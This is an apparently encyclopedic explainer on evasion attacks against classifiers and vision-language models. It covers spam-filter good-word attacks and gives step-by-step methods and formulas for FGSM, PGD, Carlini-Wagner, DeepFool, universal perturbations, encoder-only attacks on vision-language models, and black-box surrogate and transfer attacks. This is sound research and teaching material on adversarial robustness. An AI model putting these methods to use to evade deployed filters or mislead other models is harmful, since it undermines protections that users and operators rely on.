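# Evasion attacks: crafted inputs that make image classifiers and language models fail

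## What is an evasion attack, and where did the idea come from?

An evasion attack changes the input to a trained machine-learning model to make it give a wrong answer, without changing the model itself. For example, a spammer might add office vocabulary to an advertisement so that a filter delivers it, or a researcher might adjust the pixels of a photograph until an image classifier labels it an ostrich. The altered input is called an adversarial example, and the change is called the perturbation.

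*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in March 2025, first sorts attacks by the stage at which they happen. A model has a training stage, in which an algorithm sets the model's internal numbers from data, and a deployment stage, in which people run the finished model on new inputs. Evasion attacks happen at deployment, while poisoning attacks tamper with training. The taxonomy then sorts attacks by the damage they do, such as making a system unavailable or extracting private information from it. In an evasion attack, the system keeps running but returns answers that suit the attacker, which NIST classes as a violation of integrity.

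NIST's glossary defines an adversarial example as "a modified testing sample that induces misclassification or misbehavior" in a deployed model. The definition doesn't limit the size of the change, so an adversarial example can look different from the original, although many readers who meet the subject through doctored photographs assume it can't. The recipient of a padded spam message, for example, can see the extra words, but the spammer only needs the advertisement to stay legible.

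NIST lists evasion under "predictive" systems, which sort or score things, and lists attacks on text-generating systems under prompting and prompt injection. This division is partly a convention, because someone who words a request to make a finished chatbot misbehave is also altering the input to a model that nobody has tampered with.

### Scores, boundaries and gradients

A classifier takes an input and returns one label from a fixed list. It nearly always does this by turning the input into numerical features (for an email, which words occur; for a photograph, the brightness of each pixel), computing a score from them, and choosing the label from the score. One score and a cutoff are enough for two labels, but when there are many, the classifier computes a score for each and returns the label with the highest. The decision boundary is the set of inputs where the label changes, because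 the score equals the cutoff or two labels tie for the highest score. Evasion means changing an input so that it crosses that boundary while remaining the same thing for the attacker's purposes.

The loss measures how wrong the model is on an input whose true label is known. It is near zero when the model gives the true label a high probability, and it rises as that probability falls. The gradient lists, for each feature, the rate at which the score or the loss would change if that feature increased slightly. Training adjusts the model to lower the loss on fixed data, while an attacker keeps the model fixed and changes the data to raise the loss.

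Suppose a toy spam filter starts every message at a score of −1.0, adds 2.0 if the word "prize" occurs and 1.5 if "claim" occurs, and labels anything above 0 as spam. The message "claim prize" scores −1.0 + 2.0 + 1.5 = 2.5, so the filter labels it spam. Because the filter's training mail came from an office, it also gives "meeting" a weight of −1.0, "agenda" −0.9 and "minutes" −0.8. The spammer appends these three words to the message one at a time. In the table, the logistic function converts each score into a probability of spam, and the loss is the negative logarithm of that probability.

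| Message | Score | Probability of spam | Loss | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| claim prize | 2.5 | 0.92 | 0.08 | spam |
| claim prize meeting | 1.5 | 0.82 | 0.20 | spam |
| claim prize meeting agenda | 0.6 | 0.65 | 0.44 | spam |
| claim prize meeting agenda minutes | −0.2 | 0.45 | 0.80 | delivered |

This filter is linear, meaning it multiplies each feature by a fixed weight and adds up the results. The gradient of a linear score is the list of weights, which is the same for every message. So the spammer's best plan is always to start with the available word that has the most negative weight, then take the next most negative.

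A spammer who can only add words needs at least three, because the two most negative ones leave the score at 0.6. A spammer who may also misspell words needs only two edits. Writing "pr1ze", for which the filter has no weight, removes 2.0 and leaves 0.5, and adding "meeting" then lowers the score to −0.5. How hard a model is to evade therefore depends on what the attacker may do, and any claim about security has to state that first.

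### Threat models

Researchers describe an evasion attack with a threat model, which covers the attacker's goal, knowledge and capability. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), a history of the field by two of its early contributors, sets out a version that grew out of work on spam and malware.

An evasion attack can be untargeted, where any wrong answer will do, or targeted, where the attacker wants a particular wrong answer. The two are the same for a spam filter with two labels, because there is only one wrong answer. The distinction matters a lot for an image classifier with hundreds of labels, because an untargeted attacker can aim for the nearest wrong label, while a targeted attacker's chosen label may be farther away. Older papers may use these terms differently. Biggio and Roli use "targeted" for attacks on particular users or samples, and "error-specific" for attacks that seek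 a chosen wrong label.

Attackers differ in how much they know about the system they target. A white-box attacker knows everything about it, including its architecture, its trained parameters and any added defences. Few real attackers know this much, but Vassilev and colleagues say the main reason to study white-box attacks is to test a system against the worst case. A black-box attacker knows almost nothing about the system's internals and may only be able to submit inputs and read the outputs. A grey-box attacker has partial knowledge, and might know which features the model uses but not its parameters.

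Biggio and Roli doubt the claim that some attacks need no knowledge at all. An attacker always knows what the model is for, and so roughly what data it was trained on. The attacker also needs some idea of which features matter. If a malware detector works by watching programs run, inserting code that never executes will not change its score, and an attacker who doesn't know this will fail to evade it. This is rarely a problem with images, because everyone knows that the features are pixels.

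Capability covers what the attacker can change and under what constraints. In an evasion attack, the attacker must control the inputs at deployment, and in a black-box attack they can usually query the model too. The type of input also limits what they can change. Modified malware, for example, must still do its damage. In a PDF file, objects are easy to add but difficult to remove without corrupting the file, so an attacker can raise the count of a suspicious or innocent feature but not lower it.

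### Perturbation budgets and the general problem

With images, researchers usually express the attacker's limits as a single number. Write x for the original image as a list of pixel values, δ for the perturbation and x + δ for the adversarial example. The perturbation budget ε is the largest size that δ may have, and "size" needs a definition. Two are standard:

- The L∞ distance is the largest change to any single pixel.
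- The L2 distance is the ordinary straight-line distance: square every pixel's change, add the squares and take the square root.

Limits on L∞ and L2 distance permit quite different changes to an image. In a greyscale image of 28 × 28 = 784 pixels, with values from 0 (black) to 1 (white), changing every pixel by 0.1 gives an L∞ distance of 0.1 and an L2 distance of √(784 × 0.01) = 2.8. Flipping one pixel from black to white gives a distance of 1 on both measures. An L∞ limit of 0.1 therefore allows the faint change to every pixel but forbids the single flipped pixel, while an L2 limit of 1 does the reverse. Neither distance measures what a person would notice. Sliding a detailed photograph sideways by one pixel can produce a large L2 distance, though hardly anyone would see the change.

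With a budget in hand, the attacker's problem fits on one line. If y is the true label, f the model and L the loss:

maximise L(f(x + δ), y) over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

The bars around δ stand for whichever distance applies. x + δ must also be a valid input, so in an image every pixel value must stay within the allowed range. In a targeted attack, the attacker picks a wrong label t and minimises L(f(x + δ), t) instead. The spam example has the same form, with the number of edited words as the distance.

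The problem can also be reversed, so that the attacker looks for the smallest change that produces an error. The two versions measure different things, and Biggio and Roli consider confusing them a common mistake. The smallest change shows how sensitive a model is, but a real attacker has no reason to stop there. The padded message above scores −0.2, and an administrator who moved the cutoff to −0.3 would catch it (along with some genuine mail). A spammer with room for a few more office words would use them. For judging security, Biggio and Roli prefer attacks that use the whole budget, repeated at larger and larger budgets. This produces a curve of accuracy against attack strength rather than a single point that makes the model look good.

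### From spam filters to deep networks

Many accounts start the story with deep learning, the use of neural networks with many layers. *Adversarial Attacks of Vision Tasks in the Past 10 Years* (2024), a survey, treats the discovery that small changes fool deep networks as the beginning of research on adversarial attack and defence. That is about a decade late. Biggio and Roli trace the first papers to 2004 and to spam. (NIST reaches back further still, to a 1988 paper by Kearns and Li, though that work dealt with corrupted training examples and so sits closer to poisoning.)

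By the early 2000s, many spam filters were Bayesian. They estimated from past mail how strongly each word suggested spam, then combined the estimates. Spammers responded by adding random words to their messages. In December 2002 the programmer Paul Graham, who had done much to popularise these filters, argued that this would fail. He reasoned that to outweigh the words that suggested spam, a spammer would need words especially common in the recipient's own legitimate mail, such as friends' names and terms from work, which the spammer could not know.

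That argument is about the attacker's knowledge, and John Graham-Cumming of the POPFile spam-filter project tested it at a conference at MIT in 2004. Despite its title, *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (Graham-Cumming, 2006) describes two attacks that would now be called evasion. In the first, he added random words to a short spam message, and the filter let through 0.04% of the resulting messages, so Graham was right about blind guessing. In the second, each message carried a web bug, a remote image that notifies the sender when someone opens the email. Graham-Cumming trained a second Bayesian filter on which words had got through, and after sending 10,000 messages to a single user, he had a short list of words that reliably got spam past the first filter. Blocking remote images stops this attack, and he himself called the attack impractical.

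Within weeks, a correspondent on a mailing list suggested an easier method, which was to collect words from web pages that mentioned the victim's address. Graham-Cumming (2004) replied in *spam classification breaker* that he had tried this on himself. It worked less well than his own method, but his filter treated around 40% of the uncommon words near his address as purely innocent. This result weakened Graham's assumption that spammers could not find such words.

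Results varied by filter. Also in 2004, in *On Attacking Statistical Spam Filters*, Wittel and Wu made 1,000 versions of one short spam message by adding randomly chosen words. With 100 common English words added, the filter SpamBayes passed 943 of the 1,000 versions as legitimate. With 100 words from a full dictionary, it passed none, though it marked 978 as "unsure". A second filter, CRM114, caught every message in both tests. This is weak evidence about spam in general because the tests used one source message and sparse email headers, and Graham-Cumming later noted criticism of the headers. Wittel and Wu's explanation of the SpamBayes result has held up better. They said the filter passed the messages because it was designed to treat those with many good features and few bad ones as legitimate.

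Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues published a theoretical treatment the same year, in *Adversarial Classification*. They pointed out that nearly all data-mining algorithms assume the data come from a process that does not adapt to the algorithm, which is false wherever someone profits from the algorithm's errors. They modelled the conflict between classifier and adversary as a game, computed the adversary's best strategy and built the classifier that does best against it. In spam experiments, this classifier greatly outperformed one that ignored the adversary.

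The game assumed an adversary with perfect knowledge of the classifier. In *Adversarial Learning* (2005), Lowd and Meek objected that this was unrealistic and instead studied how an attacker could reverse-engineer a linear classifier. They also scored each altered message by adding up the changes to its features, weighting each change by how much the attacker minded making it. Modern perturbation budgets are closely related to that sum.

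Lowd and Meek's other 2005 paper, *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, gave the attack in the toy example above its usual name. In a good word attack, the spammer inserts or appends words typical of legitimate email. According to Graham-Cumming's summary of their tests, random words improved a Bayesian filter's accuracy, but words chosen for being more frequent in legitimate mail got spam through, and attacks that used feedback from the filter worked very well. Regular retraining weakened all of these attacks. In 2006, *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, by Marco Barreno and colleagues, looked beyond spam filters to learning systems generally and sorted attacks into those made during training and those made afterwards.

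Before 2010, researchers knew that linear classifiers were easy to evade, and that they could partly remedy this by spreading the weight evenly over many words, so that a spammer had to change more of them. They also hoped that classifiers with curved decision boundaries would resist evasion. In 2013 Nedim Šrndić and Pavel Laskov reported that the most aggressive attack they could devise on one such classifier, a detector of malicious PDF files, succeeded for only 0.025% of the samples. They suggested that the detector's complicated mathematics hid the features that mattered. Biggio and Roli observe that the attack was suited to linear classifiers and was not a serious test of any other kind.

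Šrndić and Laskov helped run a serious test the same year, reported in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017), which first appeared in 2013. The attack used the gradient of the detector's score to find which features to change and by how much, whatever the shape of the boundary. The PDF detectors they tested counted keywords in each file, and the attack could only add keywords. Linear detectors almost always failed after 5 to 10 additions. Attackers who had to work from their own imitation of the detector, trained on just 100 files, did only slightly worse. Neural networks resisted the basic attack because their scores were nearly flat far from the boundary, so the gradient gave little guidance. They lost most of that protection when Biggio and colleagues added a term that pulled each malicious file towards the features of known legitimate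 ones.

In December 2013, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, mostly from Google and New York University, described the same kind of attack in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. By Biggio and Roli's account, they were trying to interpret what deep networks learn, and expected that making a network mistake one object for another would take visible changes to the picture. They found that imperceptible changes were enough, and coined the term "adversarial examples". Their method searched for the smallest L2 change that would produce a chosen label. They made AlexNet, then a leading image classifier, label a varied set of photographs as "ostrich", though it had classified the originals correctly. The average distortion was about 0.0065 on a scale where pixels run from 0 to 1.

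Random noise is much less effective than crafted perturbations. Szegedy and colleagues added so much noise to images of handwritten digits that a person could hardly read them, and the classifier still got 51% right. Crafted perturbations about one-sixteenth as strong reduced its accuracy to zero. Some of the crafted images also fooled other models. The researchers split the training data in half and trained a network on each half. When they strengthened the perturbations made for one network, the other misclassified 43% of the altered images, compared with under 3% for random noise of the same strength.

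Their own figures are also evidence that depth was not the cause. A linear classifier of digits broke down at an average distortion of 0.062, and a network with two hidden layers broke down at 0.058. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) noted that people often read the results as a flaw in deep networks, even though linear classifiers have the same problem. Deep networks did draw attention to the subject, and Vassilev and colleagues counted more than 11,000 papers on adversarial machine learning between 2021 and July 2024.

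## How is a misleading image computed when the attacker knows the model?

A white-box attacker has the model's parameters and can therefore compute how changing each pixel would change the loss. Backpropagation, which ordinary training software uses to compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the parameters, can also compute the gradient with respect to the input with little extra computation. The methods below use that gradient either to raise the loss as much as possible within a fixed limit on the change to the image, or to find the smallest change that causes an error.

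### One step: the fast gradient sign method

Take an image x with true label y, and write g for the gradient of the loss at x, with one number gᵢ for each pixel value. If the perturbation δ is small, the loss is close to linear in it:

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ

An L∞ budget lets each δᵢ lie anywhere between −ε and +ε, whatever the other pixels do, so the attacker can maximise the sum one term at a time. Where gᵢ is positive, the best choice is δᵢ = +ε, and where it is negative, the best choice is −ε. Each term then adds ε|gᵢ| to the loss. Written for the whole image at once, this is

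x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L)

where ∇L is the gradient g, and "sign" turns each positive number into +1 and each negative one into −1. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* introduced this formula as the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). Every pixel with a nonzero gradient moves by exactly ε, however weakly it affects the loss, because an L∞ budget charges nothing extra for moving it. For a targeted attack, the attacker computes the loss for the chosen wrong label and subtracts the step instead of adding it.

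The paper's example is a photograph of a panda. GoogLeNet, a classifier trained on the ImageNet collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, labelled the original "panda" with 57.7% confidence. After an FGSM step with ε = 0.007, it labelled the image "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence, according to the caption in *Convolutional neural networks*, a radiology overview that reprints the picture. A person sees no difference between the two images. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) points out that the change is too small to store in an ordinary 8-bit PNG file. An attacker who had to send the panda as a file would need a slightly larger budget, such as 4/255, or four of the 256 brightness levels in an 8-bit image. In *Beyond Vulnerabilities*, Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025) used that budget to make the classifier VGG-19 mislabel a robin that it had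 recognised with 98.23% confidence.

FGSM also works on simpler tasks. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, the original paper used ε = 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. One neural network then misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. People can still read the altered digits, since nearly all MNIST pixels are either ink or blank paper. A linear classifier that told 3s from 7s went from a 1.6% error rate to 99%. FGSM is exact for a linear classifier with two labels, so no other attack within the same L∞ budget can do more damage.

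### How small changes add up

A 224 × 224 colour image has a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel, which makes 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values. Suppose a linear score gives every value a weight of size 0.001, some positive and some negative, and the attacker may change each value by 2/255, or about 0.0078. One such change moves the score by only 0.0000078. If the attacker matches the sign of every change to the sign of its weight, all the contributions point the same way:

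150,528 × 0.001 × 2/255 ≈ 1.18

If the signs are random, the perturbation looks just as faint, but most of the contributions cancel. The sum that remains typically grows with the square root of the number of values, so it is about √150,528 ≈ 388 times a single contribution, or about 0.003. On the logistic scale used for the spam filter above, a rise of 1.18 takes a probability from 0.50 to 0.76, while a rise of 0.003 takes it to 0.501.

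The weights in this example are invented. Smaller weights would shrink both results, but the ratio between them would stay at 388 because it depends only on the number of values. For a 28 × 28 greyscale digit, the ratio is 28. Random noise is therefore a poor test of a classifier, because an image can keep its label under any amount of noise a person would tolerate and still lie very close to the decision boundary in one particular direction. Real networks are not linear, and researchers dispute how far this calculation explains their errors.

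### Many steps: projected gradient descent

FGSM measures the slope of the loss once, at the original image, and then jumps to the edge of the budget, where the slope may be quite different. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes short steps and measures the slope again after each one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, established it as the usual strong attack for a fixed budget. With an L∞ budget, it runs as follows:

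1. Add a random amount between −ε and +ε to each pixel value, so that the search starts somewhere inside the budget.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current image and move every value by a small step α in the direction of its sign.
3. Project the result back into the budget. Any value more than ε from the original returns to the limit, and any value outside the valid range returns to that range.
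4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a fixed number of times. If time allows, start again from other random points and keep the image with the highest loss.

A pixel with an original value of 0.50 and a budget of 0.03 can range from 0.47 to 0.53. With a step of 0.01, if the pixel starts at 0.515 and its gradient is positive, it moves to 0.525 and then to 0.535, which the projection cuts to 0.53. If changes to other pixels then turn its gradient negative, it moves back to 0.52. FGSM cannot make this correction because it takes only one step. The method is called "descent" even though the attacker increases the loss, because increasing the loss is the same as decreasing its negative. Alexey Kurakin and colleagues had already used repeated steps that start from the original image, a version known as iterative FGSM.

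In *Evasion Attacks*, Hummel, Skabo and Abusaqer (2026) ran FGSM and a 20-step PGD attack on the same small MNIST network, which classified 98.63% of unaltered digits correctly. The table gives the network's accuracy under each attack.

| Budget ε | Accuracy under FGSM | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 97.7% | 97.6% |
| 0.05 | 95.0% | 93.9% |
| 0.10 | 84.6% | 75.1% |
| 0.15 | 60.2% | 32.5% |
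| 0.20 | 27.9% | 6.0% |
| 0.30 | 1.7% | 0.4% |

The two attacks are almost equally effective at the smallest budget, as expected when the linear approximation is good. In the middle of the range, the network is nearly twice as accurate under FGSM as under PGD. The figures probably understate PGD's strength at the larger budgets. Each step was 0.01, so no pixel could move more than 0.2 from its random start, and some could not reach the edge of the budget.

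PGD could get stuck at a point where every small step lowers the loss, even if far more damaging images exist elsewhere within the allowed perturbation. To see how often this happens, Mądry and colleagues restarted the attack from 100,000 random points around each of several test images. The runs ended at many different images, but their losses were very similar, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients would do much better than PGD, but acknowledged that the experiment cannot rule out isolated images with much higher loss that gradient steps would never reach.

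PGD is the natural choice for measuring a model's accuracy under a given budget, and weaker attacks can give absurd results. An attacker who can move every pixel by slightly more than 0.5 can turn any picture into the same uniform grey, so no classifier can be 70% accurate at ε = 0.7. Yet Mądry and colleagues mention an earlier paper that reported this accuracy after testing only with FGSM. FGSM remains useful where speed matters more than strength, such as when generating a new adversarial example for every image at every stage of training.

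### The smallest change that succeeds

Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, turned the problem round. Their attack has no fixed budget. It picks a wrong label t and looks for the smallest perturbation that makes the model return it, which is also what Szegedy and colleagues had done in 2013. The difficulty is that "the model returns t" is either true or false, so it has no slope to follow. Carlini and Wagner replaced it with a quantity that falls smoothly as the attack gets closer to success:

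f(x′) = max( highest score among the other labels − score of t, −κ )

The scores here are the network's raw outputs, before the last layer converts them into probabilities. Suppose κ is 0, and the network scores a photograph at 9 for "panda" and 6.5 for "gibbon", with everything else lower. If the target is "gibbon", f is 2.5, and it reaches 0 when the two labels tie. The attack then minimises a sum:

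‖δ‖² + c · f(x + δ)

The first term keeps the change small in L2 distance, and the second pushes the image towards the target label. The constant c sets the balance between them. In a test on MNIST, the attack rarely succeeded with c below 0.1, because the first term outweighed the second. With c above 1 it always succeeded, but with larger changes than necessary. The attack is therefore run repeatedly, using binary search to find the smallest c that works. Raising κ above 0 makes the attack continue past a tie until the target label's score leads every other label's by κ, which gives a larger perturbation and a more confident error.

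Cutting pixel values off at 0 and 1, as PGD does, interferes with optimisers that carry momentum from one step to the next. Carlini and Wagner instead wrote each value of the altered image as ½(tanh(w) + 1), where tanh is a smooth function with values between −1 and 1. w can then take any value, and the pixel value stays between 0 and 1. At the end, they rounded every value to one of the 256 levels that an image file can hold. If rounding made the attack fail, they adjusted single pixels until it worked again.

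They tried seven versions of f and found a threefold difference in quality between the best and the worst. The usual training loss, which most earlier work had used, did badly. When a network is confident that it sees a panda, the probability of "gibbon" is almost zero, and small changes to the image hardly affect it. The average slope was about one millionth at the original images and about one half at the nearest adversarial examples. A value of c large enough to start the search is therefore far too large near the boundary, and the search overshoots. Raw scores change at a much steadier rate.

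The L∞ version of the attack made the ImageNet classifier Inception v3 assign a randomly chosen wrong label every time, with an average change of 0.006. FGSM produced the chosen label for only 2% of images, whatever the step size. Iterative FGSM succeeded for 99%, with an average change of 0.01. When any wrong label would do, all three methods needed a change of about 0.004, so the attack's added complexity helped mainly in targeted attacks. A third version minimises the number of altered pixels by repeatedly running the L2 attack and freezing the pixels that contribute least. It changed an average of 48 out of 89,401 pixels to produce some wrong label.

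Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack was typically 10 to 100 times slower than earlier attacks, though no image took more than a few minutes. People use it when accuracy matters more than time, especially to check whether a proposed defence has removed adversarial examples or only stopped weaker attacks from finding them. The first defence it broke was defensive distillation.

DeepFool gives a quicker and rougher estimate of the smallest change, for an attacker who will accept any wrong label. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, started from a linear classifier with two labels, where geometry gives the exact answer. If the score is f(x) = w·x + b and the boundary is where f is zero, the shortest route to the boundary runs at right angles to it:

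δ = −f(x) · w / ‖w‖²

The length of this step is |f(x)| / ‖w‖. For example, with weights (3, 4) and a score of 5, the step is (−0.6, −0.8), which has length 1 and brings the score to 0.

With many labels, a boundary separates the current label from each of the others. DeepFool estimates the distance to each boundary by dividing the gap between the two labels' scores by the length of the difference between their gradients. The nearest boundary may not be that of the label with the second-highest score. If a label is 2 points behind and the gap closes by 1 point per unit of distance, its boundary is 2 units away. If another label is 3 points behind but the gap closes by 6 points per unit, its boundary is only half a unit away.

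A real network's boundaries are curved, so the first step usually misses the boundary slightly. DeepFool computes new gradients at that point, steps toward the nearest boundary again, and repeats until the label changes. It then increases the total perturbation by 2% to make sure the image crosses the boundary.

On GoogLeNet, DeepFool's perturbations averaged 0.19% of the image's L2 size, compared with 4.7% for FGSM, but DeepFool took 0.8 seconds to compute each one and FGSM took 0.08. This comparison favors DeepFool, because FGSM changes every pixel by the full ε and isn't designed to keep L2 distance small. Szegedy and colleagues' method is a fairer comparison. On one network for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, the two methods found perturbations of almost the same size, but DeepFool took 1.1 seconds and the older method took more than 50.

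DeepFool takes the step that looks best at the moment, so it may not find the smallest change that fools the model. Its inventors believed it came close. When Carlini and Wagner compared it with their own attack on ImageNet a year later, DeepFool's average L2 change was 0.91 and theirs was 0.32. DeepFool is therefore better suited to comparing the sensitivity of several models over thousands of images than to certifying how far any one image is from being misclassified. It also needs little enough computation to serve as a component in a larger attack.

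### One perturbation for many images

All of these methods compute a new change for each image. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, asked whether one fixed pattern could change the label of most photographs it was added to. They started with a set of training images and a pattern v = 0. For each image in turn, they checked whether adding v changed the model's answer. If it did not, they used DeepFool to find the smallest extra change that would push the image, with v added, across a boundary. They added this change to v and projected the result back into the budget. They repeated passes through the whole set until v fooled the desired share of the images.

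Six patterns, each built for a different ImageNet classifier from 10,000 images with a budget of 10 on the scale from 0 to 255, were tested on 50,000 photographs not used to build them. Each pattern changed its classifier's answers on between 77.8% and 93.7% of these photographs. Even a pattern built from 500 images, fewer than one per category, changed GoogLeNet's answer on over 30% of new photographs. These rates of changed answers differ slightly from error rates because a model may already have been wrong about some photographs.

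On photographs with a typical L2 size of about 50,000, a universal perturbation of size 2,000 changed 85% of the answers of a classifier called CaffeNet, while random patterns of the same size changed 10%. The square-root rule from the linear example roughly predicts this gap. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues estimate that a random pattern would need a size of about 20,000 to fool the classifier on most images.

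The rule does not explain why a single direction works for so many different photographs. To find out, researchers computed the shortest route to the boundary for each of many images, and these routes had much in common. They then drew a random pattern from a space spanned by 100 shared directions, out of well over 100,000 possible ones, and it fooled the classifier on nearly 38% of images they had not used to find those directions. The boundaries around different photographs evidently run roughly parallel in places, so a change that moves one photograph across tends to move others across too. The classifier also gave most of the altered images one of a few labels, which the algorithm had found by itself.

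An attacker needs white-box access and a good deal of computation to build a universal perturbation, but can then apply it just by adding the same numbers to each new image. This suits someone who must alter pictures as they arrive and has no time to optimise a perturbation for each one. Processing the training images in a different order produces a different pattern, so defenders cannot simply memorise one. Retraining one classifier on images altered with ten such patterns reduced the rate at which newly built patterns fooled it from 93.7% to 76.2%.

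### Attacking the image encoder of a vision-language model

A vision-language model answers in sentences, so it has no fixed list of labels and no boundaries between them. *Adversarial Attacks of Vision Tasks in the Past 10 Years* nevertheless describes attacks on these models as an extension of the older attacks, built on similar principles. The attacker needs a new quantity to optimise and can find one in the model's structure. An image encoder turns the picture into lists of numbers called embeddings. A small connecting module translates these for a language model, which combines them with the user's question and writes the answer. If the embeddings describe the wrong picture, the language model has no other information about the image to correct them.

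Zini, Addad and Kapusta (August 2026), in *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models*, attacked four openly released models through the encoder alone. For a targeted attack, they altered a source image to minimise the mean squared difference between its embeddings and those of an unrelated target image. For an untargeted attack, they maximised the difference between the altered image's embeddings and the original's. They started the untargeted attack by adding a little random noise, because the difference is at its minimum of zero at the original image, so the gradient is also zero and gives no direction.

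They ran 50 steps of what they call iterative FGSM, clipping each image to the budget after every step. Their pseudocode, however, uses the gradient rather than its sign. The test used 1,000 randomly paired ImageNet photographs. Each model described each altered image in one sentence. A separate small language model then judged whether the description matched the target image or, in the untargeted test, differed from the description of the original. The table gives the attack success rates, averaged over four runs.

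| Model | Targeted, ε = 0.05 | Targeted, ε = 0.10 | Targeted, ε = 0.20 | Untargeted, ε = 0.05 | Untargeted, ε = 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 9.2% | 20.9% | 25.0% | 93.7% | 97.5% |
| Granite-Vision-3.2-2B | 41.2% | 47.1% | 45.9% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| FastVLM-7B | 26.4% | 27.7% | 29.5% | 99.8% | 99.4% |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 2.0% | 1.6% | 1.6% | 93.0% | 97.1% |

The targeted results for Granite-Vision are striking because random pairing required changes as drastic as turning a dog in a meadow into a bedside lamp. In a separate example at ε = 0.05, the same model described a military tank as an ambulance. Zini and colleagues interpret the figures for Phi-3.5-Vision as a sign of robustness, but the attack may instead have been weak. Every perturbation allowed at 0.05 is also allowed at 0.20, so a competent attack should do better with the larger budget, and this one did not.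 Fifty steps may have been too few for that encoder, or the loss may have been a poor fit for it. Some random pairs will also show similar things by chance, so a 2% success rate may include very few real successes.

Despite their size, the untargeted rates need to be interpreted with caution. A budget of 0.05 is about 13/255, more than three times what sufficed for the robin, and 0.20 is 51/255, which a viewer could well notice. Zini and colleagues report no comparison with random noise of the same size and no check of the judging model against human readers. Some descriptions may therefore have been labeled "different" because the picture was visibly damaged, or because the judging model applied that label too readily.

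The claim that attacking only the encoder saves computation is easier to accept. The encoder holds between 1.6% and 18% of the parameters in these models, and leaving out the rest cut memory use on a single graphics processor from about 45% of its capacity to about 15%. On Qwen2.5-VL, an attack through the entire model ran for over 20 minutes without success, while the encoder attack took about 100 seconds. The attacker also needs to know only the encoder, which developers often reuse in several models. The 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen has the same encoder as the small version tested, so an image that misleads the encoder would give both models the same misleading embeddings. Zini and colleagues did not test whether the large model would then write the same wrong description.

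## How can a model be fooled by someone who cannot see inside it?

Backpropagation requires the model's parameters, which a company that sells access to a model usually keeps secret. An attacker without them can compute the adversarial example on a surrogate, a model the attacker controls, and rely on transfer, the tendency of such examples to fool other models too. The attacker can also send the target many slightly different inputs and work out from its outputs which changes help fool it.

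### Training a surrogate on the target's answers

Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, attacked a digit classifier that they had trained through MetaMind, an online service that hid the architecture and parameters even from its customers. They used only the labels that the classifier returned:

1. Collect a few inputs of the right kind. In one test, these were 100 digits that the researchers drew on a laptop trackpad.
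2. Ask the target to label them, and train a surrogate on the answers.
3. For each image, compute how the surrogate's score for that label depends on each pixel, and move every pixel by 0.1 in the direction that raises the score. Add the new images to the set, which doubles it.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3.

The new images lie in the directions in which the surrogate's output changes fastest, where the target's labels are most informative. Surrogates trained on random noise failed to learn. After six rounds, the set held 6,400 images, and the surrogate classified only 67% of test digits correctly, compared with about 95% for the target. Yet FGSM examples computed on it with ε = 0.3 fooled the target 78.72% of the time. Starting from 150 MNIST test digits raised this to 84.24%. The surrogate's decision boundaries only have to lie roughly where the target's do, which is possible even if the surrogate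 isn't very accurate.

Doubling the number of images every round soon requires a large number of labels, so Papernot and colleagues also tried adding only a fixed number per round. With 100 starting images, three doublings and then three rounds of 400 additions, the attacker needs 800 + 1,200 = 2,000 labels instead of the 6,400 needed for six doublings. Similar attacks on models hosted by Amazon and Google succeeded 96.19% and 88.94% of the time. The researchers had trained these models themselves, so the results are weak evidence about products that the companies had built on their own data.

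### Making examples that transfer

Often the attacker can skip the queries and use a public model as the surrogate. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) did this in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, using five ImageNet classifiers and 100 photographs that all five classified correctly. Untargeted examples made for one classifier fooled a different one 61% to 95% of the time. The changes were large, typically about 23 of the 256 brightness levels. Much smaller changes fooled the surrogate but transferred poorly to the other classifiers.

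Running an attack for more steps can make it transfer less well. Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, used the classifier Inception v3 as a surrogate for its successor, Inception v4. Iterative FGSM fooled the surrogate every time but the target only 22.8% of the time. Single-step FGSM fooled the surrogate 72.3% of the time and the target 28.2%. They attribute this to overfitting, in which an attack run for many steps finds weaknesses peculiar to the surrogate, much as a model can memorise quirks of its training data.

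Momentum reduces this overfitting. At each step, the attack adds the new gradient, scaled to a standard size, to a running total of the earlier ones:

gₜ₊₁ = μ · gₜ + ∇L / ‖∇L‖₁

It then moves each pixel according to the sign of the total. If μ is 1 and a pixel's scaled gradients over three steps are 3, 2 and −1, the totals are 3, 5 and 4, so the pixel keeps moving the same way even though the third gradient is negative. Momentum raised the transfer success rate on Inception v4 from 22.8% to 48.8%.

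Another remedy is to vary the input. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity*, randomly resized and padded the image at about half of the steps before computing the gradient. This discourages perturbations that work only at one exact size and position. In their tests on the same pair of models, iterative FGSM transferred 14.8% of the time, resizing raised this to 35.5%, and resizing with momentum raised it to 63.9%. However, according to *The Scissors Effect* (2026), resizing can reduce transfer when the surrogate has been hardened against attack.

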